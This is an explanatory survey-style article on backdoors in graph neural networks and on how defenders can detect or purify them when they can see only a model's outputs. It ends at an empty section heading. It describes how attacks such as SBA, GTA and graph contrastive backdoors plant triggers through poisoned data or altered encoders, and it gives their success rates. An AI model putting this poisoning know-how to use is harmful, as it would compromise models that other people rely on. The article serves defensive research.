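# Defending graph models against backdoors when only their outputs are visible

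## Graph models, backdoors and what a defender can see

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. Bank accounts and the transfers between them form a graph, as do the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs. It computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. People use GNNs to recommend products, detect fraud and predict the properties of chemicals.

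A backdoor in such a model is a hidden response to a pattern, called the trigger, that an attacker chose in advance. The model behaves normally unless the trigger appears in the input, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. For example, a fraud detector with a backdoor could catch ordinary fraudsters for years and still pass any account attached to the right handful of dummy accounts.

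The strongest known repairs require reading the model's intermediate computations and changing its weights, the numbers set during training. A customer who rents a model over the internet can do neither, because they receive only an output for each query. Their remaining options depend partly on which output they receive. This is easiest to see by following a graph through the model.

### From graph to label

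Four nodes connected in a row, A–B–C–D, have the features 1, 3, 5 and 7. In one round of message passing, each node replaces its feature with the average of its own feature and its neighbours' features. A becomes (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, and B becomes (1 + 3 + 5) / 3 = 3.

| Node | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 4.67 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 5.5 |

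After round 1, A's value reflects B and no node further away. After round 2 it also reflects C, because the 3 that A receives from B was computed using C's original 5. D's feature would need a third round to reach A. A GNN with K rounds, or layers, therefore lets a node influence others up to K edges away.

A real model has many features per node, and it learns how to combine them. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

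new h(v) = σ( W · φ( h(v), {h(u) for every neighbour u of v} ) ).

Here h(v) is the current vector of node v, and φ is the rule for combining it with the neighbours' vectors, such as a mean, maximum or weighted average. W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. The four-node example above uses the mean for φ, sets W to 1 and leaves out σ.

In node classification, the model labels each node from that node's final vector, for example marking an account as fraudulent or legitimate. In graph classification, it gives the whole graph one label, such as whether a molecule is toxic. To do this, it must first pool the node vectors into one, a step called "readout". Pooling the round-1 values above by averaging gives (2 + 3 + 5 + 6) / 4 = 4.

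An observer might therefore look at the computation at several points. Hidden-layer activations are the vectors after the intermediate rounds, such as the round-1 column in a two-round model. The embedding is the final vector for the node or graph. *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual design, in which an encoder turns the graph into an embedding and a much simpler classifier, often a single layer, turns the embedding into a class. The classifier's raw scores are the logits, say 2.1 for "genuine" and −0.4 for "fake". A standard formula converts these into probabilities, here about 92 and 8 per cent, and the label is the class with the highest probability. Detail is lost along the way. If a suspicious subgraph lowers the score for "genuine" from 2.1 to 0.1, the label stays the same, so someone who sees only labels can't detect the change.

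### Planting a backdoor by poisoning

If a fifth node with the feature 20 is joined to A, A becomes (1 + 3 + 20) / 3 = 8 in round 1 instead of 2. B is unaffected until round 2, when it becomes 5.33 instead of 3.33. Any GNN will pass along a disturbance like this, but a backdoored one has also learned to give a particular answer in response.

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which Yang and colleagues divide into three steps. First, the attacker inserts the trigger into a small fraction of the training examples and changes their labels to the target class. Second, someone, perhaps the unsuspecting victim, trains a model on the mix of poisoned and clean examples. Third, once the model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to any input they want classified as the target class. For a model f, an input x with true label y, a trigger Δ and a target class t, the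 attacker wants f(x + Δ) = t while f(x) is still y.

Two backdoor attacks from the start of this decade set the pattern for later ones, and each group called its own the first on GNNs. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses a subgraph as the trigger; later papers often call the attack SBA. To insert a trigger of t nodes, the attacker picks t nodes of the graph at random and replaces the connections among them with those of the trigger. The trigger is a random graph, because a fully connected one would be easy to search for. By default, it has a fifth as many nodes as the average graph in the dataset and about 80 per cent of the possible edges, and the attacker poisons 5 per cent of the training graphs.

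One of the datasets consists of 1,481 Twitter users, each represented by a graph of their followers and the accounts they follow, and labelled "fake" or "genuine". The attacker's target label was "genuine". A model trained on clean data classified 71 per cent of test graphs without the trigger correctly, and the backdoored model 69 per cent. When the attacker put the trigger into graphs of fake users, the backdoored model classified 82 per cent of them as genuine.

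Nearly all later work reports versions of these two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that a model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger-carrying inputs that the model assigns to the target class, normally excluding inputs that already belong to that class. A good defence lowers ASR and leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

Even a model without a backdoor has a nonzero ASR. Zhang and colleagues found that on a Bitcoin dataset the backdoored model reached an ASR of 0.78, but a clean model also gave the target label to 51 per cent of the same triggered graphs, because the trigger had overwritten part of each graph and there were only two classes. A perfect repair that left the trigger in the graph would therefore reduce ASR only to about 0.51, and a defence that reported 0.10 would be doing something other than restoring the clean model.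 On Twitter the clean model's ASR was 0.24, so more of the backdoored model's 0.82 can be attributed to the backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a new random trigger of the same size and density for each graph. On Twitter, this worked almost as well as a fixed trigger (0.81 against 0.82). They suspect that the random triggers were structurally alike. If so, the model had learned a range of similar dense subgraphs rather than one exact pattern, and a defender who searches for an exact repeated subgraph could miss the backdoor.

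Xi and colleagues went further in both the form of the trigger and the attacker's control, the two respects that matter for defence. In their attack, GTA, a small neural network generates a separate trigger for each input graph, including both its edges and its node features. The attacker also changes the weights of a pre-trained encoder directly, rather than only adding examples to a dataset. One loss term pulls the embeddings of triggered graphs towards those of graphs in the target class, while another keeps the embeddings of clean graphs close to what the original encoder produced. Training alternates between adjusting the encoder's weights and adjusting the network that generates the triggers.

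Because both terms concern embeddings, the attacker need not know which classifier the victim will put on top. Xi and colleagues tested this on a public encoder pre-trained on 456,000 molecules. With 1 per cent of the data from a toxicity task, GTA reached an ASR of 96.4 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 of a percentage point, whereas using one fully connected trigger for all graphs gave an ASR of 83.5 per cent. In node classification, the attacker tries to flip the prediction for every unlabelled node within K edges of the trigger, which is as far as a K-layer model can carry the trigger's influence. GTA was less effective on this task, but its lead over the fixed trigger was larger. On a network of Facebook pages, its ASR was 69.1 per cent, against 42.6 per cent for the fixed trigger.

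SBA and GTA still serve as baselines, for example in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025). Some newer attacks don't use a trigger subgraph. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) discusses one, SPEAR, that hides its trigger in the features of existing nodes and changes no edges, so a filter that looks for odd structure can't detect it.

### Backdoors without altered labels

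Labels are expensive, and many encoders learn without them. In self-supervised learning the training signal comes from the data itself. The common variety for graphs is contrastive: the trainer makes two altered views of the same graph, for instance by dropping edges at random, and rewards the encoder for giving each node similar embeddings in both. For node i the loss is

−log [ exp(s(i,i)/τ) / ( exp(s(i,i)/τ) + Σ exp(s(i,k)/τ) ) ],

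where s(i,k) is the similarity between node i's embedding in one view and node k's in the other, the sum runs over all the other nodes k, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply differences count. The loss falls when a node resembles itself across views and differs from everything else.

This formula uses no labels, so SBA's relabelling step has no effect on it. *Graph Contrastive Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can exploit the random edge-dropping instead. The trigger is one extra node with carefully chosen features. The attacker connects it to a tenth of the nodes in the target class and publishes the dataset. During training, an edge to the trigger node is sometimes kept in one view and dropped from the other. The loss then pulls together the embeddings of the same target-class node with and without the trigger, so the model learns to associate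 the trigger with the target class. On Cora, a citation network, the attack reached an ASR of 96.2 per cent with a 0.2-point loss of accuracy.

An ablation supports the explanation. ASR was 81.2 per cent when the experimenters made the edge always survive in only one view, and 100 per cent when it survived in both, so the co-occurrence of trigger and target class also contributes substantially. With no trigger node in the training graph, ASR fell to 7.4 per cent. The attacker changes no labels but must know which nodes belong to the target class to attach the trigger to the right ones.

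The victim then trains a classifier on the finished encoder's embeddings, using a small, clean, correctly labelled dataset. The classifier correctly learns which region of the embedding space belongs to each class. The encoder places a triggered node in the target class's region, so the classifier gives it the target label. The downstream classifier therefore inherits the backdoor although it has no fault of its own, and retraining it on better labels may not help. *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning* (2024) describes the same inheritance with a trigger of only three connected nodes and an encoder that the attacker trained on unlabelled graphs.

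Zhang and colleagues tested two further attacks. In the first, the attacker fine-tunes somebody else's clean encoder until it contains the backdoor, much as in GTA. On Cora this attack had a 96.3 per cent success rate but lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, enough to make a user suspicious if they had a published benchmark figure to compare against. On some other datasets the drop was small. In the second, the attacker leaves the encoder untouched and searches for a trigger node that already works on it. This succeeded for 98.5 per cent of Cora nodes, though the attacker had to alter more of the trigger node's features. It is debatable whether this "natural backdoor" is a backdoor at all, since nobody planted it, but it complicates removal because there is no clean earlier version of the model to restore.

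### How a defender ends up with outputs only

Yang and colleagues list three ways the owner of a GNN can lose control of its training: hiring a cloud company to do the training, downloading a pre-trained model from a public repository, or collecting training data from the internet. An attacker can plant a backdoor through any of them, but the defender's access to the model differs. Someone who downloads an encoder has all its weights, and someone who collects poisoned data still trains the model themselves. Outsourced training leads to output-only access when the finished model stays on the provider's servers and the customer queries it there.

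Many papers on self-supervised backdoors open with a victim who downloads a poisoned encoder, which gives the defender full access to the model. In the output-only case, a host must keep the model. *GraphProt* (2025), which proposes a defence for this setting, mentions privacy, intellectual property and the fear of extraction attacks, in which a customer copies a model by querying it, as reasons for doing so.

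### A ladder of access

The standard terms for these positions are coarse. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, defines a white-box defender as one who has the architecture, the weights, the training process and the training data, and a black-box defender as one who can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Everything else is grey-box. In *GDetox*, Sui, Zhang and colleagues assume a defender who has a poisoned encoder but not the data that poisoned it. That defender would be grey-box under the *SoK* definition, but Sui and colleagues call their method white-box. Their usage suits the question of repair better, because repair depends on whether the defender can read the parameters and hidden layers, compute gradients and change the weights. A scale with more levels of access is clearer than either scheme.

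| What the defender has | What that permits |
|---|---|
| The poisoned training data | Find suspicious examples, drop them, train a fresh model |
| Weights open to change | Fine-tune the model on clean data, or delete suspect parts of it |
| Gradients and hidden layers, read-only | Compare internal responses to different inputs; search for a trigger by gradient descent |
| Embeddings | Train one's own classifier on them; measure and correct the vectors |
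| Logits | Watch how the class scores shift when the input changes |
| Labels only | Count which label wins over many altered copies of the input |

The defender in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) has the most access. It holds the poisoned training graph and trains the classifier, but does not know which nodes carry the trigger or which class is the target. GraphProt's defender has the least access, and takes a majority vote over the labels predicted for many subgraphs. These levels of access do not nest perfectly. A defender with the training data may not have access to a model that somebody else trained on it. A customer who receives embeddings will usually build a classifier on them, and so will also have logits, labels and the classifier's weights. But the customer still cannot inspect the encoder, which contains the backdoor in the self-supervised case.

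The ladder leaves out clean data, which is a separate resource. Abad and colleagues assume in all their threat models that the defender has a trusted set of clean examples, while *GraphProt* does not require one. Two defences labelled "black-box" may differ in whether they need clean data, or more basically in whether they need details of the model's structure, so the threat model is a safer guide than the title. *GraphProt*, for example, lists an earlier method titled *Black-Box Graph Backdoor Defense* among those that use such details for fine-tuning.

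### Who holds the graph?

Even a precise description of the output doesn't specify whether the defender can change the input and query the model again, which matters more for graphs than for images. Someone who submits a photograph to a classifier can crop or blur it and try again, and a chemist can do the same with an altered molecule. GraphProt relies on this ability when it deletes suspicious nodes from the test graph and queries the model on pieces of what remains.

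Suppose instead that a payment company keeps one large network of accounts, and a merchant sends it an account number and gets back a risk score. Even if the merchant receives logits, which is fairly generous access, it can't remove any edges from the graph. If an attacker has attached dummy accounts to the account being checked, they are in the company's graph, where the merchant can't see them. Only the company can filter or subsample that graph.

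The difference partly follows that between graph and node classification, but not reliably. The Twitter experiments with SBA treat fake-user detection as graph classification, with a small separate graph for each user that a customer could in principle assemble and edit. Xi and colleagues treat illicit Bitcoin transactions as nodes in a single network of 5,664 nodes. In similar fraud problems, either the customer or the provider can control the graph, depending on how the provider has built the service. Papers that call a defence "black-box" seldom state which case they mean, even though assuming an editable input is a large assumption.

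### Removing a backdoor and keeping it asleep

Purification changes a backdoored model's weights so that the trigger no longer works. Inference-time mitigation instead changes the model's inputs or outputs so that the trigger has no effect. Papers use "removing" and "eliminating" for both, but only purification takes anything out of the model, and it needs write access to the weights. Sui and colleagues' method matches patterns in the hidden layers, and they acknowledge that a defender who sees only final embeddings or logits cannot carry out that step and should not expect the same results.

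With less access than that, a defender who claims to remove a backdoor can usually only keep it from activating. Purification happens once, and every user of the repaired model benefits. Mitigation has to run on every query for as long as the service is in use, and voting over 50 subgraphs multiplies the number of queries by 50. Anyone who reaches the model without going through the protective wrapper is still exposed to the backdoor. However, mitigation does not depend on whether a trigger works because somebody planted it or because the encoder happened to be vulnerable, so in principle the natural backdoors on Cora are no harder for it than planted ones.

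A defender who sees only outputs has one way to get a model with editable weights, which is to train a new one. Distillation trains a student model to match the outputs of a teacher, and the hosted model can serve as the teacher even without its owner's approval. The defender owns the student and can inspect and retrain it. The original keeps its backdoor, and the student may copy it if the queries include triggered graphs or graphs sufficiently like them.

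## How white-box purification works

The strongest repairs for graph models also use distillation, but the defender has the weights of both teacher and student. The defender starts with the backdoored model and modifies its weights using a small set of clean graphs. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) classifies such repairs as post-training defences, which require no control over the original training.

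GDetox, the method of Sui and colleagues, repairs a self-supervised encoder, a case where retraining the downstream classifier may not help. The defender has the suspect encoder and clean, unlabelled examples amounting to 5 per cent of the downstream dataset. They copy the encoder and improve the copy, which becomes the teacher. They then freeze the teacher and train the original encoder, the student, to match it on the clean examples. The trained student is the repaired model.

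### Training the teacher

Sui and colleagues use contrastive learning to improve the copy. They avoid fine-tuning it on labelled data because they expect labels to pull the trigger's features closer to the target class and so strengthen the backdoor. Their loss is much like the one used to train such encoders in the first place, and is computed on two randomly altered views of the graph, G₁ and G₂.

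Random alterations are mild, and over many rounds of contrastive training the embeddings of original and altered graphs can drift apart, which makes for a worse teacher. GDetox therefore adds a third view, chosen to be as disruptive as possible:

G_adv = the graph G′ that maximises L_con(G₁, G′),

where L_con is the contrastive loss and G′ must stay within a fixed distance of the original graph. By default each feature value may move by up to 0.5, and the edge changes may amount to 10 per cent of the edges.

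The defender finds this graph by following gradients. For each feature, they compute whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, move it by 0.01 in that direction, and pull it back if it has left the permitted range. Edges are either present or absent, so they can't be changed in small steps. The defender therefore gives every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means flipping the pair, which removes an existing edge or adds a missing one. Each step raises the numbers for the flips that would increase the loss most, then scales the total back to the budget.

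The teacher's full loss is

L_con(G₁, G₂) + λ · L_con(G₁, G_adv),

with λ = 1, and training runs for 500 passes over the data. The teacher learns to keep a node's embedding stable even when the features and edges around it change in the most harmful way the search can find. A trigger is also a change in features and edges that moves an embedding, so this training should weaken it.

The teacher is less vulnerable to the backdoor than the original encoder, though not by much. Sui and colleagues tested it on Cora against the version of the graph contrastive attack that starts from a clean encoder. The attack success rate (ASR) was 88.2 per cent for the original encoder, 59.7 per cent for the teacher and 0.4 per cent for the student that learned from this teacher. They repeated the experiment with teachers trained on three other kinds of altered graph.

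| Alteration used to train the teacher | Teacher's ASR (%) | Student's ASR (%) | Student's clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.1 | 25.4 | 79.3 |
| Spectral perturbation | 68.2 | 14.6 | 75.2 |
| Random edge dropping | 65.8 | 8.3 | 78.6 |
| Adversarial search (GDetox) | 59.7 | 0.4 | 83.0 |

A badly compromised teacher can produce a nearly clean student partly because the defender compares the two models on clean graphs only. The student is never trained on the teacher's response to a trigger, so it can't copy that response directly. This doesn't explain why the student, which starts out as the backdoored encoder, loses the backdoor it already had. Sui and colleagues attribute that loss to the way the student is made to match the teacher, which involves every hidden layer. In the table, a ten-point gap between the teachers' ASRs goes with a 25-point gap between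 the students', which suggests that small differences between teachers matter a good deal.

### Matching attention at every layer

An attention map gives each node one number per layer, which measures how strongly that layer responds to the node. A backdoored model may respond strongly to the wrong parts of a graph, and the idea is to correct this by making the student's map agree with the teacher's. For node v the number is

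F(v) = ( deg(v) / max deg ) · Σᵢ |fᵢ(v)|ᵖ.

Here fᵢ(v) is the i-th entry, or channel, of the node's hidden vector at that layer, and the sum runs over all channels. The absolute value stops positive and negative responses from cancelling. The exponent p, 2 by default, makes large responses count for more. The first factor is the node's number of neighbours divided by the maximum for any node in the graph, so well-connected nodes get more weight. Attention maps for images have no such factor because pixels sit in a regular grid.

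Layers differ in the overall size of their responses, so GDetox divides each map by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

ψ(F) = F / ‖F‖₂.

The alignment loss for one layer is the distance between the two normalised maps, with T for teacher and S for student:

L_AA = ‖ ψ(F_T) − ψ(F_S) ‖₂.

This example uses the four nodes in a row, A–B–C–D, and one hidden layer with two channels. B and C each have two neighbours, and A and D each have one, so the degree weights from A to D are 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.5.

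| Node | Degree weight | Student's channels | Sum of squares | Student's map | Student's map, normalised | Teacher's map, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | 1, −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.5 | 2, 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The student's map is (1, 2, 2, 4), and its length is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives the normalised column. The teacher's channels are the same for A and B but are (2, 0) for both C and D, so its map is (1, 2, 4, 2), also of length 5. The normalised maps differ by 0.4 at both C and D, so the loss is √(0.16 + 0.16) ≈ 0.57. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the student's weights so that the layer responds less to D and more to C. This graph contains no trigger, and D is an ordinary node to which the backdoored encoder happens to respond too strongly.

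If the exponent p were 1 in this example, D's entry would be (2 + 2) × 0.5 = 2, the same as B's and C's, and the map would no longer show the excess. Sui and colleagues found that p = 1 gave noticeably worse ASR and accuracy than p = 2, and that raising p above 2 changed little.

### Matching the embeddings

An attention map discards the direction and overall scale of a layer's responses. The student's layer could respond to C with (2, 0), (0, 2) or (−2, 0) without changing the map, and multiplying every response by ten wouldn't change it either. A student could therefore match the teacher's map at every layer and still produce embeddings that a classifier can't use.

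GDetox therefore adds a second loss on the final embeddings. Sui and colleagues call it the BT loss, after Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method for images. It starts from a table of correlations, C. The entry Cᵢⱼ measures how closely dimension i of the teacher's embeddings tracks dimension j of the student's across the same nodes. The loss is

L_BT = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + μ · Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ².

The first part is zero when each dimension of the student's embedding agrees perfectly with the same dimension of the teacher's. The second part is zero when different dimensions are uncorrelated, which stops the student from storing the same information more than once. Sui and colleagues print the formula without the squares, but that version would reward negative correlations, so they probably meant the squared form used in the original method.

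Suppose there are two dimensions, where the matching correlations are 0.9 and 0.8 and the others are 0.5 and 0.4. At μ = 0.01, one of the two values GDetox uses, the loss is (0.01 + 0.04) + 0.01 × (0.25 + 0.16) ≈ 0.054. Almost all of the loss comes from the imperfect agreement between matching dimensions.

The student's total loss adds up the alignment loss over all layers and then the BT loss:

L = α · Σ L_AA + β · L_BT,

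with α = 1 and β = 0.5. Training runs for 300 passes. From their ablations, Sui and colleagues conclude that the attention term does most of the purifying, while the BT term matters most for keeping the embeddings useful. The BT term is the only part of the student's loss that a defender could compute from outputs alone, although reducing it still means changing weights.

### How well GDetox works

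Sui and colleagues tested GDetox against five attacks on four node-classification datasets. After the repair, ASR was below 4 per cent in every case, and clean accuracy stayed within two points of the backdoored encoder's. On ogbn-arxiv, a much larger citation network, ASR under one attack fell from 72.0 to 2.9 per cent. GDetox needs little computation compared with pre-training. Its two stages took about six seconds on Cora and under two and a half minutes on ogbn-arxiv, using a single graphics card.

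The amount of clean data matters more than the computing time. GDetox left an ASR of 11.7 per cent when given 1 per cent of the Cora data instead of 5, and 0.2 per cent when given 9 per cent.

A low ASR alone doesn't prove that the repair removed a backdoor, because the repair could instead have made the encoder ignore all local detail. To examine this, Sui and colleagues used GNNExplainer, a tool that estimates which edges a prediction depends on, and deleted the most important edges from triggered graphs. On Cora this cut the backdoored encoder's ASR from 72.3 to 8.1 per cent, whereas deleting the same number of random edges left it at 69.3 per cent. The backdoor evidently depended on a few specific edges. The purified encoder's ASR was about 2 per cent with or without either deletion. Sui and colleagues read this as a sign that GDetox had stopped the backdoor from working through those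 edges, but the evidence is weak because an ASR of 2 per cent can hardly fall further.

In a second, more persuasive check, they identified the neighbours that mattered most to each clean node and compared them with those that mattered most in a clean model. On Cora, 84 per cent of the neighbours that the backdoored encoder relied on were also important to the clean model. After purification the share rose to 92 per cent, whereas blurring would probably have lowered it.

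None of these attackers designed a trigger to evade GDetox. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could do so by choosing triggers that produce the same attention statistics as ordinary inputs.

### GraphNAD: using labels and the relations between layers

*Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (Zhang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used the same degree-weighted attention map to repair ordinary supervised classifiers. Its method, GraphNAD, adapts neural attention distillation, a defence for image models. GraphNAD's teacher is simpler than GDetox's. It is a copy of the backdoored model that the defender fine-tunes for ten passes on clean, labelled graphs amounting to 3 per cent of the dataset.

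GraphNAD was designed for small samples because plain fine-tuning and distillation turned out to need far more data. On PROTEINS, a set of 1,113 protein graphs, the GTA attack had an average ASR of 93.9 per cent over three types of GNN. Fine-tuning on 5 per cent of the data left the ASR between 42 and 86 per cent, depending on the type, and fine-tuning on 20 per cent still left it at 63 per cent for one type. A backdoored model and its fine-tuned copy behave almost identically on clean graphs, so comparing their raw hidden vectors gives the student little to learn from. The exponent in GraphNAD's attention map enlarges the differences that remain.

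GraphNAD also compares how the representation changes from one layer to another. For layers i and j it takes the difference between their hidden representations and divides it by its length:

Rⁱʲ = (Fⁱ − Fʲ) / ‖Fⁱ − Fʲ‖₂.

The defender wants the student's relation maps to have the same distribution of values as the teacher's, and measures the difference with a Wasserstein distance. This is easy to compute in one dimension by sorting both sets of values, pairing them in order and taking the root mean square of the gaps. For (1, 3) and (2, 5), the gaps are 1 and 2, so the distance is √((1 + 4) / 2) ≈ 1.6. Relation maps have many dimensions, so GraphNAD projects them onto lines and combines the one-dimensional distances.

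By default, the total loss gives equal weight to the attention loss, the relation loss and the usual classification loss on the clean labels. The classification loss is included because two models can attend to the same nodes and still predict different labels.

With 3 per cent of the data, roughly 33 graphs for PROTEINS, GraphNAD brought ASR below 5 per cent in all twelve combinations of attack and dataset. Accuracy fell by at most six points and occasionally rose. The defender can also use clean data from other datasets. Zhang, Rao and colleagues repaired a model for the AIDS molecule dataset using molecules from two other public collections. ASR was 1 per cent or less in four of six cases, but 8 and 18 per cent in the other two, and accuracy fell from at least 97 per cent to between 81 and 96 per cent.

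### GCleaner: finding a trigger and unlearning it

Unlike GDetox and GraphNAD, which do not search for the trigger, GCleaner reconstructs a working trigger and then trains the model to ignore it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) propose this method in *No Matter What You Do*. The search relies on the fact that a backdoored model gives very similar embeddings to all triggered graphs, however different the graphs were before. Under the SBA attack, inserting the trigger raised the average similarity between graphs from 0.50 to 0.87 in a backdoored model, but only from 0.37 to 0.42 in a clean one.

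The defender trains a small network to generate a trigger's features and edges. For each clean graph, GNNExplainer identifies the nodes that matter least to the prediction, and the generated trigger replaces them. The defender then adjusts the generator by gradient descent through the backdoored model until the model gives similar outputs for all the altered graphs. If a pattern in an unimportant place can override everything else in the graph, it is probably close to the attacker's trigger.

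Trigger placement is essential. When the defender put triggers in random places on the AIDS dataset, the generated triggers still fooled the backdoored model 82 to 100 per cent of the time, but after the model unlearned them, the real attacks still succeeded 15 to 31 per cent of the time. When GNNExplainer chose the place, the real attacks succeeded 2 to 7 per cent of the time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that random placement sometimes finds a natural weakness of the model instead of the planted backdoor. Finding a pattern that triggers the target label is therefore not enough to locate the backdoor, which is a difficulty for any defence based on trigger search.

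For the unlearning step, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the model as a frozen teacher, as in GraphNAD. The student receives each clean graph G and the same graph with the recovered trigger, G′. Writing z for the student's logits and z_T for the teacher's, the main loss is

‖ z(G′) − z(G) ‖² + ‖ z(G) − z_T(G) ‖².

The first term makes the trigger irrelevant by moving the student's logits for the triggered graph towards its logits for the clean graph. With this term alone, the student could minimize the loss by giving every graph the same output. The second term prevents this by keeping the student's outputs on clean graphs close to the teacher's.

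GCleaner adds a loss on heat maps. The rationale is that matching logits alone is too coarse, because message passing spreads the trigger's influence over the whole graph. At each layer, the defender computes the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to each channel, then uses these gradients to weight the channels and score each node. The node scores form a heat map, and the loss penalizes differences between the student's heat maps for G and G′.

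Using 3 per cent of the data, GCleaner left an ASR below 7 per cent in all sixteen combinations of attack and dataset. Using 1 per cent of the data, it left an ASR of about 10 per cent. Its result against SBA on a Bitcoin dataset is weak evidence that it removes the backdoor. The ASR fell to zero with an accuracy of 67.9 per cent, but 845 of the 1,174 graphs belong to the class that the attacker was not targeting, so a model that always chose that class would also have an ASR of zero, with an accuracy of about 72 per cent. The AIDS results are better evidence because four-fifths of those graphs belong to the target class. There, GCleaner lowered SBA's ASR from 95.8 to 6.6 per cent and kept accuracy at 95.4 per cent.

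### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning is older than any of these methods and needs no teacher. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) developed it for models that recognise faces, speech and traffic signs, after observing that triggers often activate neurons that stay inactive on normal inputs. The defender runs clean validation data through the model, records the average activation of each neuron in a late layer, and deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy drops below a chosen threshold. The defender then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

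Pruning and fine-tuning each make up for a weakness in the other. Fine-tuning alone often fails because a neuron that outputs zero on every clean input receives no gradient, so its weights never change. In the speech model, fine-tuning alone reduced the attack success rate from 77 to 44 per cent, whereas fine-pruning reduced it to 2 per cent. Pruning alone fails against an attacker who anticipates it and trains the backdoor into the neurons that clean inputs use, then adds silent neurons as decoys for the defender to delete. But the neurons that carry this backdoor receive gradients from clean data, so fine-tuning can overwrite them. Fine-pruning removed this version of the speech backdoor entirely. The traffic-sign backdoors still succeeded 29 to 37 per cent of the time after the repair, although any wrong answer counted as a success there.

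Fine-pruning has done worse on graphs. In *BadImplant*, Khan and colleagues (2026) planted several triggers in one graph classifier, each with its own target class, and found that fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy while ASR stayed high. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) tested fine-pruning on a model that generates molecules. Deleting 20 per cent of the neurons reduced ASR from 100 to 67 per cent without reducing the validity of ordinary molecules. Deleting 40 per cent reduced ASR only to 47 per cent and left just 55 per cent of ordinary molecules chemically valid. Lin, Li and Wang (2024) report similarly disappointing results in *MADE* for adversarial neuron pruning, a related method that also comes from image models.

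In attention alignment, a neuron that outputs zero on every clean graph adds nothing to either model's attention map, so the alignment loss does not penalize it. If GDetox and GraphNAD still succeed, the graph backdoors in their tests probably relied on neurons that are also active on clean graphs. That would help explain why deleting the least active neurons works poorly on graphs.

### Defences that need the poisoned training graph

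Other defences train a new model from the poisoned dataset. Lin and colleagues prefer this approach because collecting extra clean data takes a lot of work. Their method, MADE, looks for training graphs with unusually dissimilar neighbours or unusually low loss, and learns masks that remove suspicious edges from the computation. A customer who has only the finished model can't use these defences.

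*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces RIGBD, which trains a model on the poisoned graph, repeatedly drops random edges, and flags the nodes whose predictions change most. It then trains a classifier to be less confident in the target class for those nodes, because deleting triggers from the data can still leave a model vulnerable. One attack succeeded on 35 per cent of Cora nodes even when the model had been trained on clean data.

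*DShield* (Yu, Ma and colleagues) trains one model with the suspect labels and another without labels, then looks for nodes on which the two disagree. It reports an attack success rate of 1.3 per cent on Cora after those nodes are removed and the model is retrained.

Two methods from 2026 use autoencoders, models that learn to reconstruct a node's features from its surroundings. PRAETORIAN, the defence in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, looks for nodes that are suspiciously easy to reconstruct or that strongly influence their neighbours' predictions. It held the average ASR to 0.55 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by 0.62 percentage points. CoGBD, from *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, treats nodes that are hard to reconstruct as suspicious, then trains the classifier to be less confident about them. Its main advantage is that it also covers triggers hidden in features, such as those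 of SPEAR, an attack that still had an ASR of over 60 per cent against RIGBD.

Reconstruction error has opposite meanings in PRAETORIAN and CoGBD because PRAETORIAN's autoencoder can memorise a repeated trigger, while CoGBD's measures whether a node resembles its neighbours.

Some signals in this second group, such as the changes in prediction that RIGBD measures when it drops edges, require only the model's predictions. A defender who can edit the graph could in principle measure them by querying a hosted model. But query access is not enough to carry out the methods below, because they all end by changing the model's weights.

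| Method | Data it reads | What it reads from a model | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDetox | 5% clean data, no labels | Activations at every layer, embeddings, gradients | The encoder's weights |
| GraphNAD | 3% clean data with labels | Activations at every layer, relations between layers, gradients | The classifier's weights |
| GCleaner | 3% clean data with labels | Logits, activations, gradients for the trigger search and heat maps | The classifier's weights |
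| Fine-pruning | Clean validation data with labels | Average activations in a late layer, gradients for fine-tuning | Deletes neurons and updates the remaining weights |
| MADE | Poisoned training set | Losses and gradients of a model the defender trains | A new model's weights and edge masks |
| RIGBD | Poisoned training graph | Predictions under edge dropping, from a model the defender trains | A new model's weights |
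| DShield | Poisoned training graph | Embeddings and feature importance, from two models the defender trains | A new model's weights |
| PRAETORIAN | Poisoned training graph | Reconstruction errors and predictions, from two models the defender trains | A new model's weights |
| CoGBD | Poisoned training graph | Reconstruction errors, from a model the defender trains | A new model's weights |

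## Ablation experiments on losing access to hidden layers

GDetox, GraphNAD and GCleaner won't work as written on a hosted model, because the customer can't change its weights. It is harder to tell how much of their success depends on reading the hidden layers, and how much a defender could keep by working only from outputs. The closest evidence comes from ablations, experiments in which researchers remove one part of a method and measure how much worse it performs.

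### What an output-only interface rules out

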